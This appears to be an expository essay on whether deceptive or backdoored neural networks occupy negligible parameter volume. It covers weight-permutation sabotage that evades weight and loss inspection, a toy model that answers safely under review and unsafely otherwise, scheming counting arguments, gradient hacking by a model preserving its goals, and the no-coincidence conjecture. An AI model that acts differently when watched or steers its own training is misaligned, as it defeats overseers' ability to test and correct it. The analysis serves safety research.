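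A complete failure would attract attention, so Grosse and colleagues also shifted one matrix by a few positions to keep a chosen number of neurons active. With four or eight active neurons, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from over 90 per cent to just over 50. Twelve active neurons were enough for normal accuracy.

The sabotaged matrices contain the same numbers as before, so a histogram of the weights does not change, and the loss curve did not look suspicious either. Grosse and colleagues also read the answers to 115 questions on programming websites about failing networks, and the advice could have exposed the attack in only four cases.

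The permuted weights still have a density, so a theorem that assumes only a density applies equally to the ordinary and the sabotaged network. The density survives because, for any given ordering of the original weights, the attack only swaps coordinates, which preserves volume, and there are finitely many orderings. If the original weights are independent draws from one distribution and the attacker shuffles them randomly within each half, the result has the same distribution as ordinary weights that fall into this arrangement by chance. For the first layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, which has 784 inputs and 392 neurons, ordinary initialisation would produce such an arrangement about once in 10^92,500 attempts.

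Someone who knows what to look for can find this arrangement easily. The smaller half of the entries in a Gaussian matrix average about 0.8 standard deviations below zero, while the 784 weights in an unaltered row typically average within 0.04 standard deviations of zero. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, planted weights in some networks are computationally hard to distinguish from unaltered ones.

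### Bad solutions with positive volume

Ordinary training can also reach bad solutions if it starts from bad parameters. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained image classifiers on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out. They then continued training with plain SGD on the original images and correct labels.

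At the end of this second stage, ResNet-18 classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but only 56.0 per cent of the test images. The same method reached 84.8 per cent on the test images from an ordinary random start. The network from the bad start had stopped at a nearby solution. Its weights moved by only 0.21 times their final length during the second stage, compared with 0.95 times for the run from a random start.

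Liu and colleagues did not measure the volume of these bad solutions, but it cannot be zero, because a network's scores change continuously with its weights. If the correct class has the highest score on every training image, it still does after any small enough change to the weights, and the network still makes the same test mistakes as long as those are not exact ties. Each bad solution is therefore surrounded by a ball of other bad solutions, which has positive volume. Both stages are also gradient descent from a random initialisation, so the final weights have a density if every step is non-singular.

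The harm done by the bad start depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues tried three common additions: random crops and flips of the images, weight decay, and momentum. Each one alone raised the test accuracy of a network trained from the bad start to between 83 and 89 per cent. With all three, the network reached 95.3 per cent from either start. So a region of bad solutions can trap one algorithm and have no effect on another, although its volume is the same for both.

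### When the loss and the test are related

Random labels also show how easily optimisation finds tiny sets of parameters. If a random network's answers were independent guesses, as the guess-and-check estimate assumes, it would match random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with probability 10^−50,000. Yet SGD fits random labels in about the same time as the correct ones, as Liu and colleagues note, citing earlier work. A set's small probability at initialisation is therefore no reason to expect training to avoid it if the loss is low there.

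The same is true of the model with the safety review. Suppose we add to its loss the term −ln(1 − s(b)), which rewards unsafe answers in ordinary use, perhaps because they complete a task faster. For at least 99.3 per cent of answers to be safe in the review and at most 0.7 per cent in ordinary use, w + b must be at least 5 and b at most −5. A standard Gaussian start satisfies both conditions with probability below 10⁻²⁹, but gradient descent with a small step size reaches such weights from every start. The loss rewards different behaviour in the two settings without containing a term for deceiving a reviewer, and the model can distinguish the settings by the input t.

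A test is strong evidence only if it had no part in training. Suppose 1 run in 10 produces a bad model, and a test catches 90 per cent of bad models without raising false alarms. If developers discard every model that fails and start again with a new random initialisation, the model they accept is bad with probability 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent. If they instead keep training a failed model until it passes, this calculation no longer applies, because the 90 per cent detection rate came from models that had not been trained against the test. Updates made to pass the test may remove the bad behaviour or only the signs of it that the test detects.

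### Deceptive behaviour does not need exceptional parameters

At w = 10 and b = −5, the model gives safe answers in the review but almost never in ordinary use. The weights don't need to be finely balanced for this to happen. For any w between 9 and 11 and any b between −5.5 and −4.5, at least 97 per cent of its answers are safe in the review and at most 1.1 per cent are safe in ordinary use.

The same reasoning applies to a large language model whose output scores change continuously with its parameters. Suppose that on every prompt in a finite set, the model's highest-scoring next token scores at least m higher than every other token. If moving the parameters by a small distance r changes no score by more than Kr, the highest-scoring token stays the same on all these prompts for any move shorter than m/(2K). The parameters of a model that answers one way on test prompts and another way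 elsewhere therefore lie inside a ball of parameters that produce the same behavior.

Such a model's parameters can lie outside every null set considered so far. Injectivity does not prevent the behaviour, and may even help it. If a test prompt and an ordinary prompt always have different internal states, those states contain the information needed to tell the prompts apart, though later layers may not be able to use it.

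Some models can distinguish many tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while a human baseline scored 0.92. These results measure only behaviour, so they do not show where the parameters lie, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use.

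### Counting arguments for scheming

If deceptive models fill a positive volume, we might try to estimate the danger by comparing their volume with that of honest models. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a *schemer* if it seeks high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It has to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it, and expect good performance to serve those goals. Carlsmith's gut estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25 per cent for goal-directed AIs that are capable of it and trained by the standard methods of 2023.

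One argument for taking scheming seriously is that an honest model needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still perform well in order to pursue it later. More of the goals that yield high reward therefore belong to schemers, so we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that, since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

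Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Nearly all of these functions are wrong on most other pairs, yet trained networks get new sums right.

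Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot give every possibility equal probability just because we know of no reason to favour one. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less.

Defenders of counting answer that we should count parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a model has 100 adjustable bits. A simple rule that fixes 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement it. A table of memorised answers that fixes 90 bits has only 2¹⁰ settings. Even a million such tables together have only about 2³⁰, so the simple rule has about 2⁵⁰ times as many. Counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise, and it is consistent with the simplicity bias of random networks.

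But the corrected count no longer shows that schemers are more common than honest models. That would require comparing the volumes of parameter space that implement each, which we can't get from a list of possible goals. One commenter on the essay argues that schemers would still have the advantage, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names the right goal. The commenter grants that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Which kind of model has the advantage then depends on whether training favours short descriptions or fast computation.

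Successful generalisation is also weaker evidence against scheming than against memorisation. A network that only memorised would fail on new examples, so success on them shows that training avoided pure memorisation. But a schemer would also do well on new examples, as long as it treated them as part of training or testing. Belrose and Pope also point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. That bias makes such a switch less likely by default, but it can't rule out one that the loss rewards, as in the two-weight model.

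When the coin in a video game always lay at the right-hand end of the level, a simple agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Another commenter on the essay notes that moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels corrected this. A vast number of wrong rules would also have fitted the new levels, but training did not find any of them. Unlike a schemer, however, the agent had no plan that depended on looking correct.

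*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show how much a probability can depend on the way we count. We draw a random chord in a circle and ask whether it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, the probability is 1/4. The term "random goal" is at least as ambiguous, because it also leaves open how the goal is chosen.

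In the discussion below that post, a critic argues that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of counting, unless friendliness is built into the way we count. The post's author replies that very few of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection readily produces them. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the more the way of counting differs from the real selection process.

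Carlsmith also considers how training might produce a schemer. A long-term goal might arise by accident and then motivate good performance, or training might create such a goal because it leads to higher reward. Training counters the first route by penalising long-term goals whenever they reduce reward. The second route requires a series of tiny weight changes that each increase reward, which Carlsmith considers a serious objection but not a decisive one. None of these arguments depends on a null set, and experiments can test their claims, which makes them more useful than a count of possible goals.

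### Could a model steer its own training?

In the cases so far, a person or the loss arranged the parameters. In *gradient hacking*, which is hypothetical, a model influences its own training to preserve its objective. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* describes an early example from Evan Hubinger, which he no longer endorses. The model in this example checks whether its objective still meets some condition and performs extremely badly if the condition isn't met. Any change to the objective then raises the loss, which should make gradient descent less likely to change it.

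The difficulty is that gradient descent can also change the check. Let g = 0 represent the model's present objective and g = 1 the one the loss favours, and let s be the strength of the check. Suppose the loss is

½(g − 1)² + ½s²g².

If s = 3, training at first moves g only to about 0.1. The gradient with respect to s is sg², which is positive, so every further step reduces s, which weakens the check and lets g increase a little more. With a step size of 0.1, g exceeds 0.9 within 400 steps.

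*Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, summarises a long group effort to build a better gradient hacker by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Suppose part of a network estimates the gradient in order to respond to it. That part can influence training only if it affects the output. But then gradient descent can adjust the connection, even if its weight is very small, and use the estimate to produce better answers.

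In Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), Beren Millidge also reports failing to construct toy examples, but says he may not have been inventive enough.

Genericity rules out designs that work only when certain weights are exactly zero or two effects cancel exactly, because a finite run from a random start has probability zero of producing them. But an unwanted structure that depends on no such exact condition can survive because the loss is nearly flat around it. If the curvature there is 10⁻⁷/η, a run of 100,000 steps removes only about 1 per cent of the structure. The cause is slow training rather than steering, and a method that adapts better to small curvatures would remove the structure sooner.

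A model might have more influence through its training data. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn more reward. Suppose one action would earn the highest reward, but the model takes it on average only once in a million attempts. In a run of 100,000 attempts, the action has about a 90 per cent chance of never occurring, in which case training cannot reinforce it. A model that avoided certain actions could therefore preserve its behaviour without access to its weights, and its parameters would still be generic.

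The failed constructions provide little evidence about this route, because they concern networks trained on fixed data. Carlsmith expects more powerful models to be better at protecting their goals, but he thinks gradient hacking would be quite difficult in general.

### The no-coincidence principle

We can also look for hidden arrangements by asking whether surprising behaviour must have an explanation in a network's structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes instead of the expected 10 per cent, we would expect to find out why.

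The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These take a string of 3n bits to another string of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, which runs in polynomial time on a circuit and an advice string, such that:

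- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

Property P is very unlikely to hold by chance. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The advice string is meant to provide a reason of this kind.

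A trained network has a surprising property, which is that its loss is far lower than a random network's. The Alignment Research Center believes that every such property has a structural explanation, though not necessarily one that people can understand. If this is right, an adversarially arranged network that passes every test and then reliably misbehaves on a hidden signal would have something in its weights that explains both behaviors.

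Even if that is true, it may not help the reviewer. The conjecture guarantees that a short explanation exists but gives no method for finding it, and the person who planted the weights may be the only one who knows the explanation.

The verifier V may also accept circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n. By the same estimate as before, it has P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit that has P, and if it accepts these because of their visible structure, it will also accept the 63 per cent that have the same structure but lack P. An adversary could look for a circuit with this structure and a hidden exception to P.

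The conjecture is disputed. If we replaced 99 per cent with 100, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. *refuting NCP* predicts that the principle will hold for many compressible systems, but not in general.

Another worry is that anyone who examines enough properties will find coincidences that have no explanation. Jacob Hilton replies on the Center's behalf that the principle has to allow for this. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, about 10 will occur by chance and need no explanation.

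Others have tried to adapt the conjecture to neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, prove that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which averages about 0.4, meets it only if we subtract that average. Such networks could replace random circuits as the baseline for what happens by chance.

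In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. This would matter for hidden triggers, because if one prompt in a billion sets off a behaviour, a test of a million random prompts has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a prompt. According to *Low probability estimation*, the team has since conjectured that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The team's theoretical work now concerns simple networks with random initial weights, which nobody has arranged to defeat the estimate.
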